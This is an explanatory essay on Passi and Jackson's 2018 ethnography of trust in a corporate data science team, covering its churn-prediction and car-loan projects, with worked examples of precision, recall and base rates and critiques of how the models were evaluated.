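# "Trust in Data Science" by Samir Passi and Steven Jackson (2018)

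## The study, its setting and the ideas behind it

*Trust in Data Science* (2018), by Samir Passi and Steven Jackson, is an ethnography of a corporate data science team. Ethnographers spend a long time with a group of people, observing them, interviewing them and joining in their activities. For six months in 2017, Passi worked alongside the team as a data scientist at a large American e-commerce and media company. Passi and Jackson published the study at CSCW, an academic conference on computer-supported cooperative work.

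Passi and Jackson ask how people in such a company come to trust a model, or fail to. They use "model" to mean the result of applying an algorithm, such as a random forest, to a particular dataset. They argue that trust comes from negotiation between teams and from translation (the work of making one group's knowledge or goals usable by another), as well as from calculation. At the company, they found plenty of what they call calculated trust, which is confidence that rests on performance metrics, statistical tests and theoretical bounds. But a score seldom settled whether to trust a model, because a data scientist and a business analyst could draw quite different conclusions from it.

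Trust here means people's willingness to rely on a system, while trustworthiness means whether the system deserves that trust. Passi and Jackson do not always distinguish the two. In the abstract they write that trustworthiness itself "emerges" from the way people resolve tensions at work, but later they write, more defensibly, of perceived trustworthiness. Six months of sitting in meetings provides good evidence of what people believed about a model, but much weaker evidence of whether they were right.

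Passi and Jackson both worked in Cornell University's department of information science. Passi trained as an engineer and then in science and technology studies, the field that examines how people make scientific knowledge and technical systems, according to his UC Irvine profile. Jackson is a professor of information science and of science and technology studies, according to his Places Journal profile. He wrote his dissertation on the computer simulations used in California's water politics, according to his IGCC page.

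### Why companies had gone unstudied

Most earlier research on data scientists at work took place in universities, which Passi and Jackson attribute to limits of access, confidentiality and non-disclosure. *Critique and Contribute* (2017), by Neff, Tanweer and colleagues, is a fair example of the research that was possible. Two of its four authors worked for one of the largest academic data science initiatives in the United States, where their research had produced 100 interviews and about 2,450 pages of notes. The other two followed energy modellers through building projects, so researchers had gained access to some professional offices, but not to the data science department of a large company.

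Passi and Jackson first studied data science in the classroom. For *Data Vision*, presented at CSCW in 2017, one of them enrolled in a graduate machine-learning course for four months in 2014, and they then observed three workshops on analysing texts by computer. In one lesson the instructor showed the class a picture of scattered dots and asked how many clusters they saw, and most students answered three. The instructor replied that nobody had yet defined what makes two dots similar, and showed other groupings of the same dots, some with two clusters and some with three. Passi and Jackson concluded that applying an algorithm takes judgement even where the procedure looks mechanical. Classroom exercises are led by an instructor who knows what they are meant to teach, whereas in a company many of the people who judge a model did not help build it and have a budget to protect.

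*Towards Creating Infrastructures for Values and Ethics Work* (2025) still lists non-disclosure agreements and corporate secrecy among the barriers that keep researchers out, and mentions interviews and document analysis as possible workarounds. Researchers can also take a job at a company, though this has its own drawbacks.

### Six months at DeepNetwork

DeepNetwork (a pseudonym, like all the names of people and companies in the study) dates from the 1990s and owns more than a hundred smaller companies in fields such as health, law and cars. Its central data science team, on the West Coast, built models for these subsidiaries and had eight to eleven members during the study, including Passi. Martin, the director of data science, supervised the team and reported to Justin, the chief technology officer. The company had a great deal of data and some patents, but it focused on business applications,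 which makes it a more ordinary place to study than Google or Facebook.

Passi applied for a job at DeepNetwork, went through the technical and behavioural interviews, and said openly that research was the main purpose. The company hired Passi as an interning data scientist, mostly because of Passi's technical skill. Passi worked there from June to November 2017, though two of the field notes quoted in the paper are dated at the very end of May. The fieldwork produced more than 50 interviews with data scientists, managers, business analysts and executives, more than 400 pages of field notes and over 100 photographs.

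Passi and Jackson analysed this material using grounded theory, a method that builds an explanation from the records instead of testing a hypothesis set in advance. The researcher attaches short labels, or codes, to passages (here they included "intuition", "mess" and "verification"), then compares passages that share a code and looks for patterns. Passi and Jackson sorted the material once by project and once by professional group. They looked first for tensions between groups and then for how people dealt with them. They chose trust as their theme only during this analysis, over others in the same notes, such as repair and invisible labour.

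A study built like this can show that something happens and how, but not how often. This limit applies to the paper's two projects, one to predict which customers would cancel a service and one to predict which borrowers would get a car loan. Passi and Jackson selected them because they displayed the tensions well. They add that the two are broadly representative of a much larger number of cases, but they do not count those cases and describe almost nothing of them, so readers cannot check the claim.

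Passi's double role helped most with the data scientists. After about four weeks their everyday conversations with Passi were mainly about technical problems, and after about two months Passi was leading two projects. But this familiarity also made interviews awkward, because colleagues asked to explain a routine step for the record would answer "but, you knew that, right?" The role caused more problems with business staff, who saw Passi as a member of the data science team and softened their criticism with phrases such as "your team did its best" and "maybe the problem is on our side". Passi had to remind them that this was a research interview and promise that nothing critical would reach Justin, Martin or the other data scientists. That probably made them more candid, but hardly completely so. The paper is therefore more likely to understate the discontent among business staff than to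 overstate it.

An insider may also go easy on colleagues, or on decisions the insider helped make. Passi and Jackson reduce this risk by leaving out the two projects that Passi led. *Requirements Nobody Wrote Down* (2026) is a more recent insider study, whose first author was a machine-learning engineer on the team it examined. It goes further by letting participants correct or contest the reconstructed episodes and having a second author review all the coding. Passi and Jackson describe no such check by participants.

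DeepNetwork could decide what data the researchers collected, its legal and human resources departments vetted the research documents, and the non-disclosure agreement barred any copying of datasets or proprietary code. The researchers alone controlled the analysis. Individuals could refuse to take part, or agree to observation but not an interview; only two people declined to have an interview recorded. The company studied in *Engaged AI Governance* (2026), also an insider study, read the finished manuscript, solely to check for commercially sensitive information. Passi and Jackson do not mention any such review. The restriction on data and code matters most for a reader, since nobody outside DeepNetwork can rerun the models and see whether the staff judged them well.

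### Three older ideas about trust

Steven Shapin and Simon Schaffer, historians of science, studied how Robert Boyle persuaded people to believe experiments they had not seen. Boyle's air-pump, built in 1659 to draw the air out of a glass globe, was so expensive and unreliable that only a handful existed over the next decade. In *Seeing and Believing*, a chapter of their book *Leviathan and the Air-Pump*, Shapin and Schaffer (1985) explain that in Boyle's programme, something only one man had witnessed could not count as a fact. Boyle therefore sought more witnesses. He performed trials before an audience and named the most distinguished spectators, since a gentleman's or a professor's word was trusted more than a peasant's. He also published instructions so that others could repeat the work, though few managed to. And he wrote reports so detailed that readers could picture the scene and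 assent to it from a distance, which Shapin (1984), in *Pump and Circumstance*, calls virtual witnessing. Passi and Jackson argue that proprietary data and fragile analyses make this kind of witnessing difficult in data science. Their term "algorithmic witnessing", for technically retracing a model, echoes Shapin's.

Passi and Jackson take their explanation of why numbers carry authority from the historian Theodore Porter, whose *Trust in Numbers* (1995) traces the spread of quantification in public life to officials and professionals whose judgement outsiders distrusted. Someone who follows a numerical rule is hard to accuse of favouritism. Porter called quantification "a way of making decisions without seeming to decide", and treated it more as a remedy for institutional distrust than as a sign of superior knowledge. If he is right, a metric's authority depends partly on who needs reassuring,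 and the same figure may satisfy one department but not another.

The sociologist David Stark studied organisations whose members value things by different standards. Stark called these heterarchies, and the definition quoted in *Dossier David Stark* (2013) describes their units as "laterally accountable according to diverse principles of evaluation", meaning that people answer to colleagues who judge by other criteria, as well as to a boss. Princeton Alumni Weekly summarises Stark's three cases, which were a Hungarian machine-tool maker, a New York new-media start-up and a Wall Street investment bank. In each, Stark argued, friction between standards helped the firm cope with an uncertain market. Passi and Jackson see something similar at DeepNetwork, and it underlies what they call deliberative accountability, in which people with different expertise assess a system together. Stark's idea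 fits DeepNetwork only loosely, because the company also had a chain of command and owned the subsidiaries it served. Passi and Jackson themselves note that who has the final word may vary between companies.

### Counting hits and misses

Passi and Jackson group what they saw into four tensions: whether a performance figure has one clear meaning, whether results should match the staff's intuition, whether the data are credible, and whether anyone can explain what a model does.

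A model that makes a yes/no prediction can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways. In an invented example, a company has 1,000 customers, 100 of whom are going to cancel, and a model flags 150 as likely to cancel.

| | Customer cancels | Customer stays |
|---|---|---|
| Model flags the customer | 45 true positives (TP) | 105 false positives (FP) |
| Model does not flag the customer | 55 false negatives (FN) | 795 true negatives (TN) |

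Four quantities follow from the table.

- Precision is the share of flagged customers who do cancel: TP / (TP + FP) = 45/150, or 30%.
- Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of cancelling customers whom the model finds: TP / (TP + FN) = 45/100, or 45%.
- Specificity is the share of staying customers whom the model leaves alone: TN / (TN + FP) = 795/900, or about 88%.
- The base rate is the share of all customers who cancel: (TP + FN) / (TP + FP + FN + TN) = 100/1,000, or 10%.

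Flagging customers at random would, on average, give a precision equal to the base rate. In this example, a precision of 30% is three times what guessing would achieve, even though it sounds poor. If the base rate were 30%, the same precision would be no better than guessing.

Precision also moves with the base rate even when the model behaves in the same way. Dividing every count by the total number of customers gives

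precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)).

If recall stays at 45% and specificity at 88.3%, a fall in the base rate from 10% to 2% cuts precision from 30% to about 7%. Doctors meet the same effect when they test for a rare disease. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* says that precision rises and falls with how common the disease is. It advises treating sensitivity and specificity as stable properties of a test, though it notes that they can shift somewhat in practice.

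Accuracy, in the ordinary sense, is the share of all predictions that are correct. It equals (TP + TN) divided by the total, which is 84% in the example. A useless model can still have high accuracy, since one that never flagged anybody would be 90% accurate here.

In footnotes on both projects, Passi and Jackson define "accuracy" as the number of cases the model flagged correctly divided by the total number it flagged, which is normally called precision. It doesn't measure how many cancelling customers the model missed. In their discussion, however, they use the ordinary sense of accuracy, taking 75% to mean that the model succeeds on three quarters of the data. They also describe the remaining quarter as a mixture of four kinds of mistake, although only false positives and false negatives are mistakes. The invented model above is 84% accurate by the ordinary definition but 30% accurate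 by the one in the footnotes.

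## Predicting which customers will cancel

DeltaTribe, one of DeepNetwork's subsidiaries, provided online customer management services to thousands of clients, including dental, veterinary and car businesses. It wanted to know which clients were likely to cancel, or "churn", so that it could contact them before they did. When Passi arrived, two of DeepNetwork's data scientists, David and Max, had already tried several approaches and settled on one model each.

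David's model used subscription data, such as the services a customer had enabled and their platform settings. The company collected this data monthly and had 24 datasets covering two years. Max's model used action data, which recorded the parts of the platform a customer opened and when. The company collected this data daily, but each day's data overwrote the previous day's, so Max had much less history. Max's model still had higher precision, at about 30% compared with about 20% for David's, though Passi and Jackson call these figures accuracy.

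David and Max both believed that more data was better. The scores seem to contradict this, but the two models also used different algorithms (gradient boosting and a random forest, which both combine many decision trees), so the scores aren't enough to tell whether the data or the algorithm made the difference. Precision also depends on how many customers a model flags, because a model that flags only the clearest cases will usually score higher. Passi and Jackson don't say how many customers each model flagged.

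Martin, the director of data science, and Parth, a business analyst at DeltaTribe, were disappointed in both models. Parth had expected a "silver bullet" with 80% or 90% accuracy, and said in October that the real figures had "shattered" those expectations. The scores never rose, but the data scientists became less disappointed over the following months because they came to value the score less.

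### What a score of 30% means

In an invented example, a company has 10,000 customers, 500 of whom will cancel. A model flags 1,000 customers, and 300 of those cancel. The model has therefore raised 700 false alarms, missed 200 cancellations and correctly left 8,800 customers unflagged.

- Precision is 300/1,000, or 30%, the same as Max's score.
- Recall is 300/500, or 60%.
- Specificity is 8,800/9,500, or about 92.6%.
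- Accuracy in the ordinary sense (all predictions that are right) is 9,100/10,000, or 91%. A model that flagged nobody would score 95%.

Daniel, the data science team's project manager, distrusted single scores for this kind of reason. He complained that when business teams hear "90% accuracy", they think each flagged customer is 90% certain to cancel. He preferred to spell out the four possible outcomes. The model in the example is 91% accurate, yet seven in ten of the customers it flags will stay, which supports his complaint. But the complaint doesn't fit the figures his own team was reporting. If "accuracy" means precision, 90% accuracy means that nine in ten flagged customers will cancel, and the business teams had understood it correctly.

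Parth's mistake seems instead to have been comparing 30% with something close to 100%. The data scientists compared it with zero. Daniel said that even bad results were "more than what you know now", and Passi and Jackson describe the score as 30 more than zero. The score should be compared with the base rate, which is 5% in the example, so a precision of 30% is six times what guessing would achieve. If the base rate were 20%, Max's model would be only one and a half times as good as guessing, and David's would be no better than guessing.

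Passi and Jackson don't report the base rate at DeltaTribe or how far ahead the models were predicting. The base rate depends on that period, since more customers cancel within a year than within a month. Readers therefore can't tell whether the early disappointment or the later contentment was justified.

Published results may encourage hopes like Parth's. Researchers often test churn models on a public IBM table of 7,043 telecom customers. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026), an audit of work on this table, notes that several studies report accuracy between 95% and 99%, and treats such figures as a warning sign. Even 80% accuracy would be a modest achievement on this table. About 26.5% of the customers leave, so a model that always predicts "stays" is right about 73% of the time, as *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Customer Churn Prediction in Telecommunications* (2026) points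 out.

David, Max and Daniel also argued that the scores were low because churn is extremely hard to predict, not because the models were bad. David said that customers might want to save money, or their boss might have told them to cancel, and "you can't know that". This is plausible, though models elsewhere have scored much higher. In *ChurnNet* (2026), a random forest and a gradient boosting model reached a precision of about 75% on data with a 1:4 imbalance, which would make the base rate 20%. Much of the gap could be due to that base rate. If only 5% of customers left, the same recall and specificity would give a precision of about 40%.

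DeltaTribe's record-keeping may also have been part of the problem. Max's model scored higher even though the company discarded its data every day, and it might have done even better with two years of archived actions. Until somebody tried that, missing records were as good an explanation for the low scores as unpredictable customers.

### A list ranked by risk

At first the results listed customer IDs, each labeled likely or not likely to cancel. Most of the "likely" labels were wrong. The data scientists then gave each customer a probability of cancelling and ranked the customers, highest first. Martin compared the ranking to a list of people who are going to die, and suggested that the business team contact those at the top. He explained, "By doing this we deemphasize the 30%."

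Sorting the customers gives the business team a choice that was hidden in the labels, though it doesn't make any prediction more correct. To produce a yes/no label, somebody has to decide how high a probability counts as "likely". *From Network Experience to Subscriber Retention* (2026), which tests churn models for mobile operators, describes how a lower cutoff catches more of the customers who will leave but also produces more false alarms. DeltaTribe could go as far down the ranked list as its budget allowed.

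Ranked lists also have their own measure, lift, which is the churn rate in one part of the list divided by the average churn rate. In *e-Profits* (2025), the top tenth of the list had a lift of 3.01 on the IBM table. The invented model, which also flags a tenth of its customers, has a lift of 6. Yet its precision is 30%, while precision in the top tenth of the IBM list would be about 80% (3.01 × 26.5%). Because lift compares the model with guessing, it might have served Martin better than playing down the score.

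Parth and Charles, another business analyst at DeltaTribe, thought the probabilities were helpful but incomplete. Charles said they showed which customers to go for, but not why. The reasons matter because someone phoning a customer who may cancel needs to know what to talk about.

Other data scientists also work hard to manage their clients' expectations. Kross and Guo (2021) interviewed ten of them, half in industry and half in academia, for *Orienting, Framing, Bridging, Magic, and Counseling*. These data scientists started building trust before a project began, by doing reliable work and showing an interest in the client's field. Seven of the ten described earning this trust and later relying on it to manage a client's expectations, for instance when they had to say that something couldn't be done. One blamed AI hype for leading clients to expect "very glamorous sorts of results" and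 then feel let down. Several described doing something like counselling when they had to present bad news.

Much of this fits DeltaTribe, where Parth lowered his hopes only after the scores arrived. But Kross and Guo didn't interview any clients, so their account of counselling comes entirely from the people who do it. Most of those people analysed data to inform decisions and didn't build predictive models. Passi and Jackson also interviewed people on the business side, and what a data scientist might call managing expectations sounds harsher when Parth describes it. Kross and Guo do recognise that a sympathetic data scientist may make poor results look better than they are. Martin's ranked list came close to doing this, although it was also more useful than the labels.

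### Finding every customer or avoiding false alarms

Jasper, DeltaTribe's chief technology officer, judged the models by another standard. In an interview in November, he imagined that DeltaTribe contacted 2,700 customers a month and that 500 customers were likely to cancel. If all 500 were among the 2,700, he said, "that's gold for me". A list of 1,000 that included all 500 would be even better, but that could come later.

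Jasper's first target amounts to a recall of 100% and a precision of about 19% (500/2,700), slightly below that of David's model. So Jasper would have accepted the precision that fell far short of what Parth expected, as long as the model identified every customer who was going to cancel. Passi and Jackson don't report either model's recall, which Jasper cared about most.

He didn't want to save money by neglecting customers who needed attention. He also thought DeltaTribe's current approach was so inefficient that a model could improve on it enormously "without being perfect", and that precision could wait because "you don't want to optimize too soon".

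The data scientists tuned their models for specificity instead. They reasoned that if a model rarely flagged healthy customers, those it did flag would be at risk, and DeltaTribe would waste nothing on customers who weren't. They thought this could meet both of Jasper's goals. The invented example shows what happens as the cutoff moves along a single ranked list.

| Customers flagged | Of these, cancel | Precision | Recall | Specificity | All predictions right |
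|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | undefined | 0% | 100% | 95% |
| 400 | 200 | 50% | 40% | 97.9% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 300 | 30% | 60% | 92.6% | 91% |
| 2,500 | 450 | 18% | 90% | 78.4% | 79% |

Even at a specificity of 92.6%, 70% of the flags are false alarms. Customers who stay outnumber those who cancel by 19 to 1, so a small error rate among those who stay produces many false alarms, in this case about 700 (7.4% of 9,500). For 90% of flags to be correct with recall still at 60%, specificity would have to be above 99.6%. The data scientists were right that higher specificity tends to raise precision, but when few customers cancel, specificity has to be extremely high for precision to be high.

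Tuning for specificity doesn't help with Jasper's first goal. A stricter cutoff on the same list can't find more of the cancelling customers and will usually find fewer. A model that flags nobody has perfect specificity. Passi and Jackson obscure this when they write that the team hoped to improve "recall as well as sensitivity", which are two names for the same quantity. They probably meant recall and precision, the two goals Jasper had set out. They also describe tuning for specificity as minimising incorrect predictions, although specificity doesn't count the cancelling customers a model misses.

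The ranked list could have settled much of this disagreement. Jasper could have worked through the top 2,500 names at first and the top 400 later, without asking anyone to retune the model. But Passi and Jackson don't describe Jasper and the data scientists discussing their goals, and Jasper's interview took place five months after the business analysts saw the results. The data scientists in Kross and Guo's study tried to discuss goals at the start. One of them would ask whether a client needed predictions one month ahead or twelve, and what the ideal results table would look like.

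### Familiar features as a check

On 9 June the data science team presented its results and a feature importance list to Parth and Charles. A feature is a measurable attribute of a customer, such as whether they have enabled email, and the list showed how much weight the model gave to each one. Within minutes, both analysts called the results useful. According to Passi and Jackson, the analysts based this judgement solely on the list. Someone mentioned performance metrics once in the hour-long meeting, and nobody looked at individual customer accounts.

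Daniel said that email and voice services, communication and general use of the platform all ranked highly. Martin asked whether this matched the analysts' intuition. "Definitely!" Charles replied. "These are things we already focus on." Everyone in the meeting took this as a good sign, since the models had found familiar facts without any knowledge of the business.

The match is weaker evidence than it looked. The models could use only the features that DeltaTribe recorded, which were mostly about services and use, so any list of important features was likely to contain something familiar. A typical importance score also doesn't show whether a feature makes cancelling more or less likely. Daniel's suggestion that engaged customers tend to stay is sensible, but he may have supplied the direction himself. Passi also found in interviews that business staff tended to be polite about the data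 science team's work. Parth called the results useful in June but spoke of shattered expectations in October.

Parth challenged the list, asking why a feature that DeltaTribe considered important wasn't in the top ten. Daniel answered that the company might already be acting on it. If staff look after customers who show a particular warning sign, those customers stop cancelling, and the sign no longer predicts cancellation. He expected the features now at the top to fall in the same way once DeltaTribe acted on them. He added that models use "a lot of complex math" and can reveal things that people don't know or fully understand.

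This can happen, but it doesn't fit well with what Charles had said. DeltaTribe was already focusing on the top-ranked features too, so by Daniel's reasoning their importance should also have dropped. Perhaps the company's efforts had worked for one feature and failed for the others. David had 24 months of subscription data, so if the data included the missing feature, he could have fitted the model to earlier months and checked whether that feature's importance had declined. Passi and Jackson don't mention anyone doing this.

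With explanations like Daniel's available, it is hard to see what list of features would have counted against the model. A familiar feature was taken as confirmation, and an unfamiliar or missing one could be taken as a discovery. Passi and Jackson saw the opposite complaint in another project, where business staff rejected a model because its results completely matched what they already knew and gave them "no new information". They were objecting to the model's usefulness, though, which is little evidence of whether its predictions were right.

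A list can still expose gross errors. If the most important feature were the customer's ID number, or something that DeltaTribe recorded only after a cancellation, the analysts would have good reason to reject the model. Jasper suggested another check, which was to find out which factors had gone into a counter-intuitive finding and how the data scientists had weighed them. He didn't automatically distrust such findings. His check is better than comparing a result with one's expectations, because a surprising result can pass if the work behind it was sound.

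Judging a model by its features can badly mislead people. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) built a model for bail decisions that relied on race and gender, which law students had said it should not use. They then showed 41 law students either the model itself or one of three simplified explanations, each of which matched at least 97% of the model's predictions. Only 9.1% of those who saw the model trusted it enough to deploy it, compared with 88% of those whose explanation left out race and gender and included features they expected, such as earlier jail terms.

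The expected features may not have mattered much. An explanation without race, gender or those features still persuaded 70%, and with only about ten students in each group, the difference between 70% and 88% could easily be chance. Lakkaraju and Bastani also designed their explanations to mislead, and nothing suggests that Daniel or Martin meant to mislead anyone. But at DeltaTribe too, people may accept a model because of a list of features that tells them little about whether they should trust it.

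### What a pilot could test

At the end of the June meeting, Parth and Charles agreed to run pilot tests to see whether using the results lowered the churn rate, so DeltaTribe didn't have to rely on the list alone. The tests could show that the model didn't work, and Martin said in August that he was willing to call a model a failure if a pilot showed that. Passi and Jackson don't report the result, or whether the pilot took place.

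A pilot of this kind tests the company's contact with customers as well as the model, and contact can backfire. *The Perils of Proactive Churn Prevention Using Plan Recommendations* (Ascarza, Iyengar and Schleicher, 2016) reports an experiment with 64,147 customers of a South American mobile phone company. The company phoned 54,089 of them, chosen at random, to recommend a plan that would have saved them money based on their past use, and offered them extra credit to switch. Over the next three months, 10% of this group left, compared with 6% of the customers who weren't phoned. Ascarza and colleagues suggest that the calls reduced customers' inertia and drew attention to how much they had been overspending. If DeltaTribe's calls had a similar effect, a pilot could fail even if the model had ranked the customers perfectly.

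The customers most likely to leave may be the wrong ones to contact. In a randomised test in *Guardrailed Uplift Targeting* (2025), customers with very low retention scores responded negatively to messages meant to keep them. The company did better by contacting only 6.47% of its customers, chosen by their likely response. In *Ascarza's "Retention Futility"*, Grewal (2019) summarises a study that reached a similar conclusion using simulations based on field data from a wireless provider and a membership organisation. Martin's advice to start with the customers at greatest risk assumes that they can still be persuaded.

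DeltaTribe could have tested the model and the contact separately by not contacting a random half of the top-ranked customers. If that half cancelled much more often than customers lower on the list, the ranking was good. If the contacted half cancelled less often than the other half, the contact helped. Without this comparison, DeltaTribe couldn't distinguish a customer whom a phone call had persuaded to stay from one who was never going to cancel.

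## Predicting which borrowers will get a car loan

AutoServe, another of DeepNetwork's subsidiaries, collected the details of people who wanted a car loan but had a poor credit score, usually between 300 and 600, or little credit history. The trade calls lending to these people special financing. AutoServe sold each person's record, or "lead", to car dealers and lenders. A lead included the person's address, salary, employment and mortgage. AutoServe wanted to predict which leads would end in a loan before it sent them out, because dealers who kept receiving leads for people they couldn't finance were likely to stop buying.

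Max, who had built one of the churn models, took on the project, and AutoServe assigned a business analyst, Ray, to work with the data science team. Dealers and lenders had different requirements for approving a loan, so the team first treated the task as matching each lead with the dealers and lenders most likely to offer financing. By mid-June 2017, the task had changed to predicting whether a person's credit score was above 500.

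### Incomes over $5,000 a month

On 31 May, Max told a meeting that more than 50,000 applicants earned over $5,000 a month. He couldn't see why anyone with that income would need special financing, and he suspected noise in the data. "I need to fix that first," he said. Martin replied that a person's current salary doesn't show whether they need such a loan, and said, "Don't fix anything, please!" Justin added that these applicants might have built up debts or filed for bankruptcy.

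Passi and Jackson use this exchange to show that people judge data by their experience of the business as well as by statistical checks. They credit the correction to "business personnel", although Martin ran the data science team and Justin was DeepNetwork's chief technology officer. The two managers had a good argument against deleting the records, but they had only shown that the incomes could be genuine. Passi and Jackson don't mention anyone checking a sample to see whether they were.

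### How 500 became the target

Ray distrusted the data for a different reason. AutoServe gathered some leads online, bid for others and got the rest from affiliates, and each source provided different information. A few affiliates gave a range for the person's credit score. "Never realistic," Ray said, "but we pay money and we have this data." AutoServe had ranges for only about 100,000 of its roughly 1,000,000 leads. Suppliers also used different ranges, so one might put a score of 490 in 476–525 and another in 451–500.

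Ray wanted credit scores because two people with the same age, income, and housing payment could have "wildly different" ones. A dealer might finance one and turn the other away, and AutoServe couldn't tell them apart.

While Max was trying to reconcile the ranges, the business analysts found a shortcut. Market analysis and some word-of-mouth wisdom suggested that people with scores above 500 were very likely to get a loan. Max no longer had to reconcile ranges such as 376–425 and 401–450, since both were below 500. He now only had to tell people with scores above 500 from those below, and the model no longer had to account for individual dealers.

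Ray's own example shows why this was still a hard task. If two people look identical in AutoServe's records but have different credit scores, a model that works from those records has to give them the same answer. Predicting their credit scores from age, income and housing payments could not solve this, because both people would get the same predicted score.

### What the deleted leads did to the result

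The range 476–525 straddled the cutoff, and Max complained that it held too many records. He tried several ways of handling them, but each made the model less accurate. Eventually he deleted every lead in that range, and the model's accuracy reached 76%. Max admitted that this was imperfect but thought it a good way forward. Martin had forbidden him to touch the high incomes, but Passi and Jackson record no objection to this much more consequential deletion.

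Max had a good reason not to train the model on these leads, since nobody knew which side of 500 they were on. But AutoServe wanted predictions for the 900,000 or so leads that had no score, and it couldn't remove the borderline cases from those because it didn't know which they were. The model therefore achieved its 76% on an easier task than the one it would have had to do.

As an invented example, suppose 80,000 leads remain after the deletion and the model flags 40,000 of them as above 500. If 30,400 of those flags are correct, precision is 76%. Suppose also that Max deleted 20,000 leads, half of them above 500, and that the model does no better than chance on these. With them put back, the model flags 10,000 more leads, 5,000 of them correctly, and precision falls to 35,400/50,000, or 70.8%. If Max had deleted as many leads as he kept, it would fall to 63%. Passi and Jackson don't say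 how many he deleted.

*Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022), a survey of errors in published uses of machine learning, describes the same mistake in a study that tried to predict autism but left out the borderline cases. Those are often the hardest to diagnose, so leaving them out is likely to make a model look better than it is. At AutoServe the borderline leads also had no known answer, which makes deleting them easier to excuse. But some suppliers may have ended a range at 500, and a lead they placed in 451–500 would be close to the cutoff but clearly below it, so Max could have tested the model on leads like that.

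Passi and Jackson say the model was accurate for about three quarters of the leads, which was better than chance, "or 50/50". But the 76% is a precision, as in the churn project, meaning the share of flagged leads that the model got right. It should therefore be compared with the base rate, which is 50% only if half the remaining leads are above 500. The table changes only the base rate and keeps the number of flagged leads at 40,000, of which 30,400 are correct.

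| | Half of the 80,000 leads are above 500 | Three quarters are above 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Leads above 500 | 40,000 | 60,000 |
| Precision of the model | 76% | 76% |
| Precision of flagging at random | 50% | 75% |
| Recall | 76% | 51% |
| All predictions right | 76% | 51% |

If three quarters of the leads have scores above 500, the model is barely better than picking leads at random. It also misses 29,600 people with scores above 500.

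Passi and Jackson don't report the base rate, but it may have been well above half. A chart from FICO, the credit-scoring company, shows that in April 2025 about 3.5% of US consumers scored below 500 and 14.4% scored between 500 and 599. So about 80% of consumers below 600 scored at least 500. AutoServe's applicants in 2017 may have had worse credit than these consumers, since many came to it because they had trouble borrowing. But if their base rate was near 80%, a precision of 76% would not have been impressive.

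The 100,000 leads with known ranges may also have differed from the rest, because they came from a few suppliers. A data scientist interviewed for *Measurement as Bricolage* (Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) abandoned a model over a similar problem. The model predicted the results of coeliac disease tests well, but only patients who already looked ill to a doctor had been tested, and the clinic wanted to use the model on everyone. AutoServe could have checked for differences by comparing the incomes, ages and loan outcomes of leads with and without a known range.

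### How a model works and why it chose this person

AutoServe's staff were unimpressed by the score and unsure how the model had produced its results. Bart, a project manager there, remembered a PowerPoint with some numbers and the name of a technique. "I personally felt that we weren't evaluating the model," he said. To him, it was more like being asked whether they liked the numbers, which they didn't. Max tried to explain, but the formulas soon overwhelmed the staff.

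Max had used a neural network, which passes data through layers of simple connected units. During training, the strengths of the connections change until the network's answers fit the known cases. This explanation is the same for every applicant, but most of the business staff wanted to know why the model had made a particular decision, such as putting one person above 500 and another below. Particular decisions are much harder to explain because each one depends on a great many connections at once.

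Max argued that understanding how the model made decisions was "not that important". He said that a child learns to say "hi" back without anyone asking why, and that people use stock-market charts without knowing how they work. But people usually trust a tool they don't understand because it has worked before, and Max's model had no such record.

Martin made a better case. He was willing to describe the algorithm, its strengths and weaknesses, and how the team had tested it. One test was tenfold validation, in which a model trains on nine tenths of the data and predicts the remaining tenth, repeating until every tenth has been predicted. But he couldn't say why one customer scored 0.9 and another 0.84, so he asked for "implicit trust" that the outputs were correct, followed by "explicit verification" in a pilot, which would show whether lenders thought the leads had improved.

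AutoServe's staff did not trust the model enough even to pilot it, and Max went back to work on it. They had some reason to be cautious, since a bad batch of leads could drive away the dealers AutoServe was trying to keep. But a small pilot would have limited that risk, and it was also the test most likely to expose what was wrong with the 76%. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* notes that people who build commercial models are often advised to try them on a small scale because this can reveal inflated scores.

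DeltaTribe's analysts, by contrast, had agreed to a pilot of models with much lower precision. They had seen a list of features they recognised, while AutoServe's staff had seen formulas. That may explain the different answers, though the two companies also differed in their staff, their data and what they stood to lose.

AutoServe wouldn't have learned about the deleted leads from either kind of explanation. A description of neural networks doesn't cover the data behind a particular one, and a reason for one person's result wouldn't cover the people missing from the test. AutoServe's staff also needed to know what Max had removed and why.

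The data scientists defended opaque models as a trade-off of some understanding for better predictions. Passi and Jackson don't say whether Max compared the neural network with a simpler model, so it isn't clear that AutoServe would have gotten better predictions in return. In research on predicting civil wars, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* found that complex models such as random forests had no substantive advantage over logistic regression, a much older method, once the errors in the original studies were corrected.

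### A second account of the project

*Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) evidently describes the same project under different pseudonyms. AutoServe becomes CarCorp, Max becomes Alex and Ray becomes Ron. In both papers, the data scientist says on 13 June 2017 that a dealer "will simply kill the deal", and the analyst compares two similar applicants in an interview on 8 November.

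Passi and Barocas explain why the team gave up on matching. The business staff had argued about what made a lead good. Some looked at the person's salary, and others at whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They settled on whether a particular dealer could finance the person. But dealers gained little by telling AutoServe which loans they had approved, so few did. The data scientists said they couldn't match leads to dealers without that information.

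The federal Fair Credit Reporting Act barred AutoServe from getting exact credit scores from credit bureaus without each person's explicit consent. People had no reason to consent, since AutoServe didn't decide who got a loan. It had to rely on scores that people themselves reported to affiliates, and on score ranges from lending agencies that had permission to check.

AutoServe ended up relying on a chain of proxies, or measurable stand-ins for what it cared about. A good lead came to mean one that a dealer could finance. The dealer's decision was a proxy for that, and a score above 500 was a proxy for the decision. Some evidence supported the last proxy, because AutoServe predicted financing better when it added the known score ranges to its data. But Max's model had to estimate the score, which added another source of error.

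Guerdan and colleagues call this kind of move "swapping", where a team changes the outcome it predicts when the first choice doesn't work. The 15 data scientists they interviewed, all in education or healthcare, were often flexible about whether an outcome captured what they wanted to measure, but several had fixed minimums for how well a model had to predict it. One switched from heart problems to kidney problems as a measure of diabetes complications because heart problems were hard to predict. AutoServe's team did something similar when it accepted a crude stand-in for a dealer's decision and then deleted leads to get a better score.

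Max also looked for more data. Free tax statistics by zip code didn't improve the model. The team considered buying data from Experian, a credit bureau, but Max said he couldn't know whether the data would help until they had bought it, and he wasn't persuaded by the description of it. Two months later the project stopped for lack of progress.

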